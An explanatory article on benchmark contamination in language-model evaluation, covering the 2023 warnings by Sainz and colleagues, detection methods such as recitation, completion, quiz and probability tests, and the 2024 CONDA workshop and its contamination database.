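# Benchmark contamination: research on leaked test data and the CONDA workshop

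## What benchmark contamination is and the 2023 warning

Benchmark contamination is the presence of benchmark material in an artificial intelligence model's training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to score and compare models. If the questions, and perhaps the answers, were in a language model's training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. A few developers were already checking for this by 2018. It became a general concern in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, after a warning from a group centred on the University of the Basque Country. In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) argued that nobody knew the extent of the problem and that it was probably corrupting published research.

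### Why a test must be unseen

Benchmark makers usually divide their data into parts called splits. The training split holds solved examples for a model to learn from. Researchers use the development split (also called validation) to compare settings during development, and they keep the test split back until the end. A test score is useful mainly as an estimate of how the model would do on new items of the same sort, and it stops being one once the model has learned from the test items.

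This arrangement worked well when the people who tested a model had also trained it. With large language models, the researcher who runs a benchmark normally had no part in the training. The developer first pre-trains the model to predict the next word across a pre-training corpus, a very large body of text taken mostly from the web. Next comes fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples that teach the model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. After release, the developer may keep improving the model with what users type into it. If the model is closed, outsiders cannot inspect its training data.

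Much of the argument depends on zero-shot and few-shot tests. In a zero-shot test, the model gets a description of the task and no solved examples, while in a few-shot test it gets a handful of examples. A good result in either supports the strong claim that the model can do a task with almost no specific teaching.

### Early cases

Sainz and colleagues built their case partly on leaks that others had already documented. The first concerned C4, a corpus of about 156 billion tokens (words and word pieces) filtered from an April 2019 snapshot of the public web archive Common Crawl. Developers had used C4 to train T5 and other models. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) searched it for copies of test items that were exact except for capitals and punctuation. The highest and lowest shares they found both came from QNLI, a dataset in which a model must judge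 whether a sentence answers a question. C4 contained 53.6% of the sentences, which come from Wikipedia, but only 1.8% of the questions. For XSum, a benchmark of news summaries, C4 contained 15.5% of the reference summaries, which are the answers.

The 2023 paper overstates this work by summarising it as showing that C4 held test splits crawled from the code-sharing site GitHub. Dodge and colleagues found many standard classification datasets on GitHub, but they found no copies when they searched the unfiltered web crawl for phrases from those files. By contrast, *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open corpus of three trillion tokens, reports that the corpus contained entire datasets from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two popular collections of language-understanding tasks, and more than 90% of the test set of HumanEval, a programming benchmark. The corpus's builders removed documents with flagged paragraphs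 before training their own small model, OLMo-1B.

OpenAI reported the other early cases itself. Its researchers tried to remove all benchmark overlaps from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that they instead flagged every test item that shared a run of 13 words with the training data, then scored the model again on the remaining items. Scores on most benchmarks barely changed. The researchers marked the results on two reasoning benchmarks, PIQA and Winograd, with an asterisk, and withheld results on five language-modelling datasets that were almost entirely in the training data. They acknowledged that the unflagged items might happen to be easier, which would hide an effect of memorization.

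OpenAI also disclosed in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had accidentally included portions of BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, in the training set, and it left that benchmark out of its results. It had deliberately added part of the training splits of MATH and GSM8K, two sets of mathematics problems, to improve the model's mathematical reasoning. OpenAI advised readers to treat the GSM8K score of 92% as between a true few-shot result and the result of training for that benchmark. Sainz and colleagues concluded that nobody should compare that score directly with other models' zero-shot scores.

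### The ChatGPT test of June 2023

All of these disclosures came from people who could search the training data, but no outsider could search ChatGPT's. In June 2023 most of the same Basque group prompted the model instead. In *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues sent it a one-line request to generate the first instances of a named dataset, specifying the split and the file format.

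Their main example was CoNLL-2003, a twenty-year-old set of news text in which annotators had marked the names of people, organisations and places, as well as miscellaneous names. ChatGPT reproduced the opening of the training split exactly, giving the sentence "EU rejects German call to boycott British lamb", then the reporter's name and the dateline, each with the correct labels. It could also produce items from the development and test splits, including the annotators' mistakes, such as a label that marks China as a person. These mistakes are the strongest evidence that it had seen the data, because a model that was merely good at recognising names would have labelled China as a place.

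The group then ran the same request on other datasets and sorted the results into three categories. They called a model "contaminated" if it produced real items with their labels, as ChatGPT did for the question-answering set SQuAD 2.0 and the inference set MNLI. "Suspicious" meant it produced only characteristic features of the dataset, such as the format or identifiers. For ACE05, an information-extraction dataset, ChatGPT wrote a well-formed entry with a plausible document number, but no such entry exists. "Clean" meant nothing in the output resembled the dataset.

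A model's recitation of a passage shows that the passage was in its training data, but not that the whole split was. When the group checked ROOTS, the open corpus used to train BLOOM, they found only the first sentence of CoNLL-2003, with its annotations. Opening lines probably circulate in tutorials and documentation, so a model may know them and little else of the dataset. It is harder to explain the test split items that ChatGPT recited in this way.

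The finding cast doubt on at least three papers that had used CoNLL-2003 to measure how well OpenAI's models recognise names with few or no examples. Two were preprints about ChatGPT, *Zero-Shot Information Extraction via Chatting with ChatGPT* and *Evaluating ChatGPT's Information Extraction Capabilities*. The third, *CodeIE*, tested GPT-3 and the code-writing model Codex, and ACL 2023, a leading conference in the field, had accepted it. The December paper added another ChatGPT preprint to the list and reported that two coding systems, WizardCoder and GitHub Copilot, had recited the training split. The group showed that the evidence was unreliable but did not rerun any of the experiments, so the papers' conclusions may still be correct.

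Sainz and colleagues distinguish two harms. The first is a wrong ranking, in which a contaminated model looks better than a clean rival and people choose it. The second, which they consider worse and make their main concern, is a wrong scientific conclusion. For example, *CodeIE* argues that models trained on code are better at few-shot information extraction than models trained on ordinary text. But GitHub hosts several copies of CoNLL-2003, and a model trained on code may well have learned from them. If so, the advantage might come from the leak rather than from training on code, and a reader could reject a correct rival hypothesis because of the result.

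### Guidelines, raw text and annotations

Contamination comes in degrees, and the 2023 paper distinguishes three kinds by what the model has seen.

*Guideline contamination* involves only the instructions written for the human annotators. The ACE05 data requires a paid licence, but its guidelines are free on the web and contain detailed definitions and worked examples. A model trained on them has an advantage in a zero-shot test over one that was not.

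*Raw text contamination* occurs when training data contains a benchmark's underlying text without the labels. MultiCoNER 2, a name-recognition dataset, takes its material from Wikipedia, which nearly every pre-training corpus includes. Wikipedia's raw text reveals part of the answer because its link markup shows where many names begin and end. Raw text often reveals much less. OpenAI's researchers found that over 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks overlapped with GPT-3's training data, but in every overlap they examined, the training data contained the passage and not the questions and answers.

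*Annotation contamination* involves the labels themselves, as with CoNLL-2003. The damage depends on which split leaked. If the test split leaked with its answers, the experiment is void, because no part of the score reliably measures performance on unseen items. A leaked training or development split does less harm. Models are meant to learn from those splits, so a comparison with other models that used them is still fair. But the result can't be called zero-shot or few-shot, since the model may have trained on thousands of solved examples. GPT-4's result on GSM8K is an example of this.

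### How test data gets in

Most discussion has concerned pre-training, where the quantity of web text makes complete filtering unrealistic. No developer can know every dataset that people will later use to test the model. The 2023 paper proposes only that developers keep out the well-known benchmarks and let researchers search the corpus.

Fine-tuning is the second way benchmark data can enter a model. Leaks at this stage should be rarer, because researchers who publish instruction datasets normally document what is in them. The paper identifies machine-written text as the main risk. Many developers fine-tune small open models on the output of a stronger closed one (Alpaca and ShareGPT are early examples of such data). If the stronger model has memorised a benchmark, its output can include benchmark items, and the smaller model can then learn them even if its developer never used the benchmark.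 Paying people to write the examples may not prevent this, because crowd workers had begun to use language models for the job.

Researchers can also leak test data to a model after its release, when they evaluate it. To measure how often this could have happened, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, collected 255 papers from roughly the first ten months after ChatGPT's release, of which 212 evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on text typed into the ChatGPT website but not on text sent through its programming interface, so the reviewers counted only papers that had used the website. Of the 212 papers, 90 (about 42%) had done so. Together they exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, and more than half of the datasets were exposed almost in full.

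Balloccu and colleagues argue that such data may be more useful for training a model than a copy on the web, because users send test items together with instructions for solving them and sometimes with the answers. It is also harder to filter, since the items arrive cut, reworded or wrapped in other text. Their figures measure exposure and do not show that OpenAI trained on any of the data. Where a paper gave no sample size, they generally assumed that its authors had used the whole dataset, which could inflate the total. The total could also be too low, because they could not count unpublished experiments or text sent through the API before March 2023, when the policy was looser.

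Between the February and May preprints, ChatGPT's reported F1 score on CoNLL-2003 rose by almost 9 points. F1 is a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 100. Training on users' test data would explain the rise, but so would a better model or a better prompt, and the Basque group did not settle on a cause.

### Two measures of contamination

For models with open training data, Sainz and colleagues propose measuring contamination as *benchmark data overlap*, the percentage of a benchmark's items that a search finds in the pre-training corpus. This data-based detection gives direct evidence. In 2023 it was laborious because it meant searching trillions of words, but tools have since made it routine for open corpora. A public *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* now lists contamination rates and accepts new benchmarks from anyone.

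Closed models need an indirect measure, and the paper adapts one from research on memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce particular training text word for word. Take an item *s* in a dataset *d*, and prompt the model *m* with the *k* items that come immediately before *s* in *d*. If the model then generates *s*, the item is extractable. The degree of contamination is the share of extractable items:

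contamination of *m* on *d* = (number of extractable items in *d*) ÷ (number of all items in *d*)

With *k* = 3, for example, the auditor shows the model items 1 to 3 and checks whether it produces item 4, then shows it items 2 to 4 and checks for item 5, and so on through the file. If the model reproduces 200 of 1,000 items, the degree of contamination is 20%. Relying on the order of the file is a strength, because ability at the task does not help a model guess which unrelated sentence comes next. But the measure will miss a good deal of contamination because, as Balloccu and colleagues point out, some closed systems filter out text that closely matches their training data, and a model can learn from an item without being able to recite it. Other model-based tests, which ask a model to complete a single item or to pick the original out of a quiz, appeared at about the same time.

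### Four calls and an open question

The paper ends by calling for researchers to develop automatic or semi-automatic ways of detecting exposure and to build a registry of cases with the evidence for each. It also calls for authors to use these tools before they run their experiments, and for reviewers to take contamination into account, with some way to flag published papers whose conclusions a leak has compromised. The group had already begun its own registry, the *LM Contamination Index*. A larger one followed from the CONDA workshop, whose *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) includes CoNLL-2003 among the sets reported for GPT-3.5.

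These demands are milder than those in the June post, where the group recommended that scientists stop using models with undocumented training data until someone proved the models were uncontaminated. The group also considered giving up every benchmark whose test answers are public, but decided that this would leave too many tasks without a benchmark.

Sainz and colleagues could not settle whether training on a test split raises a model's score when the model cannot reproduce any of it. They offer the hypothesis, which they call speculation, that memorisation and advantage go together, in which case a leak that left no trace would also do no harm. Balloccu and colleagues hold instead that training on leaked data makes a comparison unfair even where the model memorises nothing. If the hypothesis is right, a closed model that reproduces nothing in a recitation test is safe to evaluate. Otherwise,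 the leaks that matter most may be ones that no recitation test can find. *Soft contamination*, a 2026 study of the open-data model Olmo 3, examines this possibility using training text that merely resembles the test items.

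## Finding leaked test data by questioning the model

A model can fail the June 2023 recitation test even if it has seen the data, because a request for the first lines of a dataset gives it very little context. In August 2023, Golchin and Surdeanu of the University of Arizona tried a more specific prompt in *Time Travel in LLMs*, giving the model the beginning of an item and asking for the rest. This is model-based detection, which means inferring from a model's answers or word probabilities that it has seen a benchmark.

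### Completing an item from its opening

The auditor draws ten items at random from one split and writes a "guided instruction" for each. This prompt names the dataset and the split, gives the item's opening and any label, and tells the model to finish the item exactly as it appears in the dataset. A control prompt, the "general instruction", asks the model to complete the same opening without naming the dataset or split.

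The paper's example comes from the validation split of WNLI, a dataset for testing whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another. The first sentence describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and ends "It waited at the top." The missing second sentence is labeled as following from the first. With the guided instruction, GPT-4 wrote "The cat waited at the top", which matches the dataset exactly. With the general instruction, it wrote that the cat was at the top of the tree after the dog had chased it. One match this short is weak evidence, because the missing sentence only replaces "it" with "the cat", and a model that knew WNLI's format could have guessed it.

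Golchin and Surdeanu therefore tried two rules for judging the whole sample of ten. The overlap rule scores how closely each completion resembles the original, using either ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences, or BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity in meaning. It marks the split as contaminated if the guided completions score significantly higher on average than the general ones. Golchin and Surdeanu attribute any gain to exposure because, they reason, only the names differ between the two prompts. But in the WNLI example the guided prompt also requires an exact match, and a dataset's name could lead the model to imitate its style.

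The match rule uses only the guided completions. GPT-4 gets a few human-judged examples, then checks the ten completions for exact and near-exact copies. One exact copy or two near-exact ones are enough to mark the split as contaminated.

Golchin and Surdeanu tested both rules on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using two splits from each of seven datasets, for a total of 14 settings per model. The match rule was right in all 14 settings for GPT-4 and 13 for GPT-3.5. The overlap rule was less consistent. With ROUGE-L, it was right in 13 settings for GPT-4 but only 7 for GPT-3.5. The recitation test, the baseline, was right in 11 settings for GPT-3.5 and none for GPT-4, where it returned "suspicious" every time. Golchin and Surdeanu attributed the GPT-4 result to filters that stop the model from reproducing copyrighted text.

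The "right verdict" came from two human judges, who read the same completions and applied the same rule of one exact or two near-exact copies. The accuracy figures therefore show that GPT-4 can replace a human reader at this task, but not whether OpenAI had trained on the splits, which nobody outside the company knew. The GPT-3.5 result is less impressive than it looks, because the judges marked only one of the 14 splits as contaminated and the match rule scored 13 of 14 by labeling every split clean. The GPT-4 result is more informative, because the judges marked half of its splits as contaminated.

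In a smaller experiment that did use known training data, Golchin and Surdeanu took three training splits that the judges had considered clean for GPT-3.5 and trained the model further on part of each. The retrained model produced at least one exact copy from every split. For an item about Jupiter's moons, the original model had written a long paraphrase of the opening, while the retrained one gave the actual sentence from the dataset, "Jupiter has twelve moons." GPT-4 also produced at least two near-exact copies from the training split of GSM8K, part of which OpenAI had said it used in training. These checks show that the method can detect a leak, but not how often it misses one.

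Later work made completion tests more convincing by adding better comparisons. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, did so for 3.8%. Neither model completed any problems from a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after both models. If Qwen could predict the endings of problems it had not seen, it should have completed some of the new ones too.

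### The Data Contamination Quiz

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Data Contamination Quiz*, ask the model to pick out the original test item from a set of options, which demands less memory than copying out the rest of an item. GPT-4 first rewrites the item several times, replacing words with synonyms but keeping the meaning, sentence structure and label. The model under test must then answer with a single letter, choosing from five options: the original, three reworded versions and "None of the provided options". In one question, the original news summary has the hotel chain Premier Inn "investing £35m in opening three new hotels", while a reworded version has it "allocating £35m for the opening".

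Language models tend to favour certain positions in a multiple-choice list, whatever the options contain. To measure this, the auditor first gives the model a bias quiz with four reworded versions and no original. Any position from A to D that the model picks in fewer than a fifth of the questions counts as "non-preferred". The auditor then repeats the quiz with the originals in each non-preferred position in turn, and takes the highest score as the upper estimate of contamination. In a bias quiz of 100 questions on the training split of the news dataset AG News, GPT-4 chose A 29 times and "none" 71 times, so B, C and D were non-preferred. With the originals in those positions, it picked them 88, 80 and 75 times out of 100 respectively, so the upper estimate was 88%.

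The lower estimate uses Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of correct answers in the best quiz, and p_e is how often the model chose that same position in the bias quiz. In one test, GPT-3.5 answered 87 of 100 questions correctly, so p_o = 0.87. With p_e = 0.08, the formula gives (0.87 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08) = 0.79 / 0.92 = 0.8587, which is the reported lower bound of 85.87%.

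That test was one of a set of controls. Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets that were too new to be in either model's original training data: MeetingBank, which contains meeting summaries, and AuTexTification, which is for research on detecting machine-written text. They then gave each model quizzes of 100 items, with all, half or none of the items taken from the 1,000.

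| Model and dataset | Estimate at 100% contamination | At 50% | At 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MeetingBank | 85.87–87% | 46.31–49% | 0–3% |
| GPT-3.5, AuTexTification | 66.29–70% | 44.68–48% | 0–5% |
| Llama 2, MeetingBank | 84.21–85% | 45.83–48% | 0–2% |
| Llama 2, AuTexTification | 72.63–74% | 44.21–47% | 0–2% |

The completion method found at most 1% in any of these conditions, even when the model had trained on every item.

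When the model has trained on half the items, the quiz estimates the overall share of leaked items more accurately than it identifies which ones leaked. On AuTexTification, GPT-3.5 picked the original for 35 of the 50 items it had trained on (70%) and for 48 of the 100 items overall, so it must also have picked the original for 13 of the 50 it had not trained on. The 15 misses and 13 false alarms nearly cancelled out. Across the four quizzes with this even split, the false alarm rate works out at between 10% and 26%, well above the 2% to 5% in the controls, where the model had trained on none of the items.

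### Why one method finds 0% and the other 82%

For GPT-4 and the test split of IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, completion finds no contamination and the quiz finds 82%. The figures are 0% and 80% for the test split of Yelp, 0% and 77% for the test split of SAMSum, a dataset of dialogue summaries, and 1% and 60% for the validation split of RTE, another inference dataset. The human judges in the first paper had called all four splits clean. If the quiz is right, at least four of the 14 verdicts behind the perfect score for GPT-4 were wrong.

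The 0% result from completion is weak evidence that the split is clean, because the method found almost nothing even in models that had certainly trained on the items. Filters also make completion less reliable. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 refused to continue an IMDB review, citing copyright, although the June version had completed it exactly. Both versions correctly answered the quiz question about that review.

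The quiz might also indicate contamination where there is none. GPT-4 could choose a person's original wording over versions full of substituted synonyms without having seen any of them before. It may also recognise its own phrasing, since it wrote the reworded versions. Neither the bias quiz nor the kappa correction can detect a preference for originals, because the bias quiz contains none.

If models generally preferred original wording, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 should have often picked the unseen originals in the 0% control, but they picked at most 5% of them. The higher false alarm rates in the half-and-half quizzes weaken this evidence, and there was no such control for GPT-4. The differences between models and datasets also point towards memory, since a simple preference for natural wording would probably vary less. Llama 2 scored at most 14% on the IMDB quiz, so the originals were not obvious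 to every model. GPT-3.5 scored 13% on Yelp but 79% on XSum's news summaries.

On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the quiz estimated GPT-4's contamination at up to 57%, while OpenAI's search of the training data had found about 25%. Golchin and Surdeanu think the quiz detects more contamination because OpenAI's text matching was approximate, but the quiz could also be overestimating it. The 82% for IMDB is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 had seen a substantial part of the split, but it doesn't reliably show how much. Giving GPT-4 the same quiz on reviews written after its training would have shown how much of the 82% came from a preference for original wording.

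### Word probabilities and item order

Other tests use the probabilities that a model assigns to each word. The simplest assumes that a model assigns higher probabilities to text it was trained on than to new text. A variant called Min-K% averages only the probabilities of the least likely words, since text from the training data should contain fewer very unlikely words. Others compare a test item's probability with that of a reworded copy, or with the probability that a second model gives it. All of these tests need access to word probabilities, which many providers of closed models do not offer.

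Item order allows a more rigorous test. The order of the questions in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary, so there is no reason for a model that wasn't trained on the file to assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. If it does, the auditor can calculate how improbable that result would be by chance. Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability* that this test detects a dataset only if it entered the training data as a file. The test misses paraphrases and items that were added one at a time.

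In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) reviewed 50 papers and identified eight assumptions that detectors rely on. Completion tests, for instance, rely on the assumption that a model can reproduce what it has seen, although earlier studies had found that this usually takes repeated exposure. Prompts that name the dataset work only if the model learned to link the name to the items, which it can't do if the items were copied to a web page without the name.

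They then tested three of the assumptions on open models with known training data: that a model gives text it has seen a higher probability, ranks the words of that text among its top predictions, and is more certain how the text continues. For each dataset, they compared up to 1,000 items from the training split with up to 1,000 from a held-out split. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen seen item above an unseen one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

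All the detectors performed close to chance on pre-training data, but on fine-tuning data their results ranged from near chance to an AUC of 0.994 on one medical dataset. Fu and colleagues suggest that models learn general patterns rather than individual items from a huge pre-training corpus, while fine-tuning sets are far smaller and leave a stronger trace. Detectors could also appear to work when the seen and unseen items came from different subject areas, because the AUC then depended mostly on which area was easier to predict.

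The same flaw affects several standard tests of detectors, which use text from before a model's training cutoff as seen and text from after it as unseen. Braun cites work showing that a classifier can separate such sets by topic and style without consulting the model. Braun's own study used closely matched texts to look for traces of exposure in the internal activations of open models. One result looked significant at first (p = 0.0075), but the p-value rose to 0.0745 once the analysis included the uncertainty in its correction. The method was inconclusive even on models that researchers had deliberately contaminated.

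### Reasoning models, translations and closed systems

Since 2024, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its own solutions reach correct answers. This training does not directly make the benchmark's text more probable, so the usual sign of a leak may never appear. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested five existing detectors on two open models that had benchmark problems added to this stage of training. The detectors had average AUCs between 0.42 and 0.59.

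Their own detector, Self-Critique, prompts the model to solve a problem, then to give a different solution from its first. It compares the model's uncertainty at each step of the two answers. If the patterns are very similar, the model has probably learned a fixed way of solving the problem that earned rewards in training. Self-Critique averaged 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on the other. Both scores are better than chance, but at 0.70 it still ranks the wrong item higher in three out of ten comparisons. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that ten detectors mostly performed near chance on models that had trained on benchmark questions with worked reasoning. It also found that reinforcement learning weakened the signals of earlier leaks.

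Translation can hide a leak too. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four small open models on Arabic versions of questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. All four then scored higher on the English original. Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K%, did no better than chance at identifying the leaked questions in English, and a test in which the models had to fill in a hidden answer option gave a clear signal for only some of them. Checking whether a model gives the same answer in several languages revealed more, but Abbas and colleagues do not treat consistent answers as proof of exposure, since they may have other causes.

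The most recent black-box audit, which needs only the model's output, works well on older open models and poorly on current ones. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) asks a model to predict selected words in a document twice, once with related passages and once without. The added passages usually improve predictions on new text but tend to disrupt predictions that the model has memorised. On 11 open models with known training data, the method separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.95. The unseen datasets all dated from after the models' training, so differences in topic and style may account for some of the separation.

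Lau and colleagues also tried the test on five more recent models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, which made the audit unreliable. Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models continued the text, but datasets that these models had very probably seen scored about the same as material from 2026. They explain that strong models predict ordinary text so well that extra context rarely changes the answer. The test may therefore become less sensitive as models improve.

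### What a positive and a negative result establish

The strength of a positive result depends on what else could have produced it. Qwen completed more than half of MATH-500 word for word, while a similar model could not and Qwen itself failed on newer problems. Chance can't plausibly explain this, and the result establishes that the text was somewhere in the training data. It doesn't show whether the model learned the text from the dataset itself or from a copy on another website, or how much of the model's score depends on having seen it. Lau and colleagues hold that black-box evidence alone cannot prove that a developer used specific data. Their objection is fair when the claim names a source, but weaker when the claim is only that the model has seen the text. A high quiz score or AUC supports a weaker conclusion than word-for-word completion, because it may partly reflect differences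 in wording, topic or date.

A negative result shows very little unless the same test has already detected a known leak of the same kind in the same model. Researchers can create a known leak in an open model by training it on benchmark items. They can rarely do this with closed models, although OpenAI's fine-tuning service made it possible with GPT-3.5. In the Arabic experiment, scores rose even where the English tests found nothing, which is evidence against the suggestion by Sainz and colleagues that a leak that leaves no trace is harmless. To show that a model is uncontaminated, an auditor would need to search its training data.

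## The CONDA workshop and its database of contamination cases

Sainz and colleagues compiled their *LM Contamination Index* by hand. In 2024 members of the group helped set up a larger registry, open to anyone with evidence, as part of the first Workshop on Data Contamination (CONDA). Sainz, Iker García-Ferrero and Eneko Agirre of the University of the Basque Country organised the workshop with Jon Ander Campos of the AI company Cohere and three researchers from Bar-Ilan University and the Allen Institute for AI: Alon Jacovi, Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg. The workshop took place in Bangkok on 16 August, during the ACL conference.

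### Papers and talks

CONDA's organisers noted in their call for papers (2024) that the field had no agreed definition of contamination and no standard way to keep contaminated results out of publications. They invited work on both problems, and on documenting datasets, making models forget leaked data and setting conference policies. According to the proceedings, *The First Data Contamination Workshop* (2024), they received 16 submissions and accepted 13. Only three of the 13 appear in the proceedings, because authors could also present work they had published or meant to publish elsewhere. The topics included hidden watermarks that let a dataset's owner prove it was used in training, leaks in tests of code generation, and, in a paper by Mehrbakhsh and colleagues, differences between test items that can confuse contamination analysis.

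The workshop had four invited talks. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, argued that researchers should measure data as carefully as they evaluate models. Jesse Dodge, who had led the search of C4, spoke about contamination in web-scale corpora. Dieuwke Hupkes of Meta asked how much contamination there is and how much it matters, and later co-wrote a study of the same questions. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen argued that nobody had shown that language models have "emergent properties", in the sense of abilities that go beyond their training. Showing that would require knowing what the training data contained.

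### From submission to entry

The workshop also ran a shared task, a joint project open to all researchers. Evidence of contamination was scattered across papers, blog posts and social media, so CONDA asked people to send it to one public database by 1 July 2024. Contributors submitted evidence through a pull request, a proposed change to a shared file that anyone can read and discuss before the file's owners accept it.

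David Stap of the University of Amsterdam submitted one such request on Hugging Face, *Likely FLORES contamination for Claude 3 Opus*, about a machine translation benchmark. Contributors first state on the form whether the dataset was found in a pre-training corpus or in a trained model, and Stap reported a model. They then name the dataset and the model or corpus, and list the contaminated splits, with a percentage for each if they have one. Stap entered "Unclear". The last fields are for the type of evidence, data-based or model-based, and for a paper that supports the claim.

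Stap's evidence came from a study by Maxim Enis and Mark Hopkins, who compared Claude with Google's translation system and NLLB, an open translation model. They used FLORES and a new test set made from BBC News. In translation into English, the gap between Google and NLLB was about the same on both sets, but Claude did better relative to both systems on FLORES than on the BBC text. Enis and Hopkins concluded that FLORES was in Claude's training data and that its score was 1 to 2 points too high. But Claude might just be better at the kind of text in FLORES than at news, so the evidence is suggestive at most. It also can't show which split leaked or how much of it.

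The organisers review each request in public and add each accepted case to the database as a row that links back to the request. They also accept negative findings, which contributors report as 0% contamination. Without these entries, a researcher could not tell whether a dataset missing from the database had been found clean or never checked.

*When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses another case in the database, the contamination of the open model BLOOMZ with FLORES, to study how contamination in one translation direction affects others.

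### Matching text

Many entries rely on data-based detection, where the result depends on how much text has to match.

The whole-item rule that Dodge and colleagues used on C4 rarely flags anything by mistake unless the item is very short, but it misses copies that differ by one word or lack the last sentence. OpenAI's 13-word rule for GPT-3 catches partial copies, but it also flags an item when the corpus contains a quotation or source passage used in the item but not the rest of it, as happened with GPT-3's reading-comprehension benchmarks. Neither rule can find a thorough paraphrase or a translation.

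Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, used a graded rule. Their program cuts a test question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, starting a new string at each word, and looks up every string in the corpus. The score for the question is

η = (number of strings that occur at least once in the corpus) ÷ (number of all strings)

A question is "clean" if η is below 20%, "suspicious" from 20% up to 80%, and "dirty" at 80% or more. Suppose a question yields 40 strings and a website has copied it in full except for one word in the middle. Each 50-character string holds about nine English words, so the changed word prevents about nine strings from matching. The other 31 still match, so η is 31/40 = 77.5% and the question is rated "suspicious" instead of "dirty". The search is also case-sensitive, so differences in capitalization can lower η too. η can also be too high, because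 the strings need not all come from the same page. A question made of common phrases could in principle reach 80% even if no page contains it.

Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort the dirty items by what the matching pages contained. In DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte corpus of filtered web text, 82.6% of the dirty items appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 10.9% without an answer. In a raw web crawl from January 2025, the shares were 58% and 30.2%. False alarms made up between 1% and 3.1%, depending on the corpus, and came from very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?" from a test of common sense, which matched a page of unrelated sentences. The dirty label is therefore fairly reliable, but nobody knows how many altered copies the search missed.

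### The 2024 compilation

The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* summarises the database as it stood in June 2024. The organisers had promised contributors co-authorship, so the report's 28 authors include Stap, Golchin and Surdeanu as well as the seven organisers. The report counts 566 entries from 23 contributors, covering 42 corpora or models and 91 evaluation datasets. It also counts 317 contaminated test splits.

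The report divides its entries into 432 positive and 144 negative findings, which add up to 576, not the stated total of 566. The abstract describes the 91 datasets as contaminated "sources", which readers could easily mistake for corpora or models.

A more serious limitation is that any share above 0% counts as contamination, so an entry for a corpus that contains a handful of test items adds as much to the total as an entry for one that contains the whole test split. The authors also call the detection methods hardly comparable. A result of 20% from a 13-word search doesn't measure the same thing as 20% from quizzing a closed model. The entries also depend on what people chose to check. A corpus may have many entries because it is unusually contaminated, or because it is open, well known and easy to search.

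The database is therefore most useful for looking up a particular case. A researcher about to test a model on CoNLL-2003 can check whether anyone has reported a leak and judge the evidence. The totals can't show what fraction of benchmarks has leaked or whether one model is more contaminated than another, and a missing entry is no evidence that a dataset is clean.

The database also appears to have stopped growing. By mid-2025, the data file in CONDA's *Data-Contamination-Database* had not changed for more than a year. The site had 29 discussion threads, including pull requests, the same number as in a copy from July 2024. There was probably no second workshop, since the ACL's online archive listed only the 2024 volume under *Data Contamination Workshop (CONDA)* in November 2026.

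### An automatic alternative

A registry that depends on volunteers goes out of date when they lose interest. Xu and colleagues' *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* automates the work for open corpora by applying the 50-character rule to 24 widely used benchmarks.

The FM-index, a data structure that biologists use to search genomes, makes this practical. It stores the corpus in a compressed, rearranged form, and a program finds a string by narrowing down its possible positions one character at a time. The search time depends on the length of the string and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. The index takes up 44% as much space as the text, while an earlier system from some of the same researchers took up about six times as much space as the text. The researchers indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on a single machine, and counting how often a string occurs takes seconds.

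The table shows the percentage of dirty items for five benchmarks. MMLU tests broad knowledge, AIME 2024 is a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The Pile is an open corpus from 2020, and the last three columns cover monthly crawls by Common Crawl.

| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | April 2025 | May 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
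| SQuAD | 2.8 | 40.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 74.2 | 7.3 |
| MMLU | 13.2 | 28.4 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 13.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

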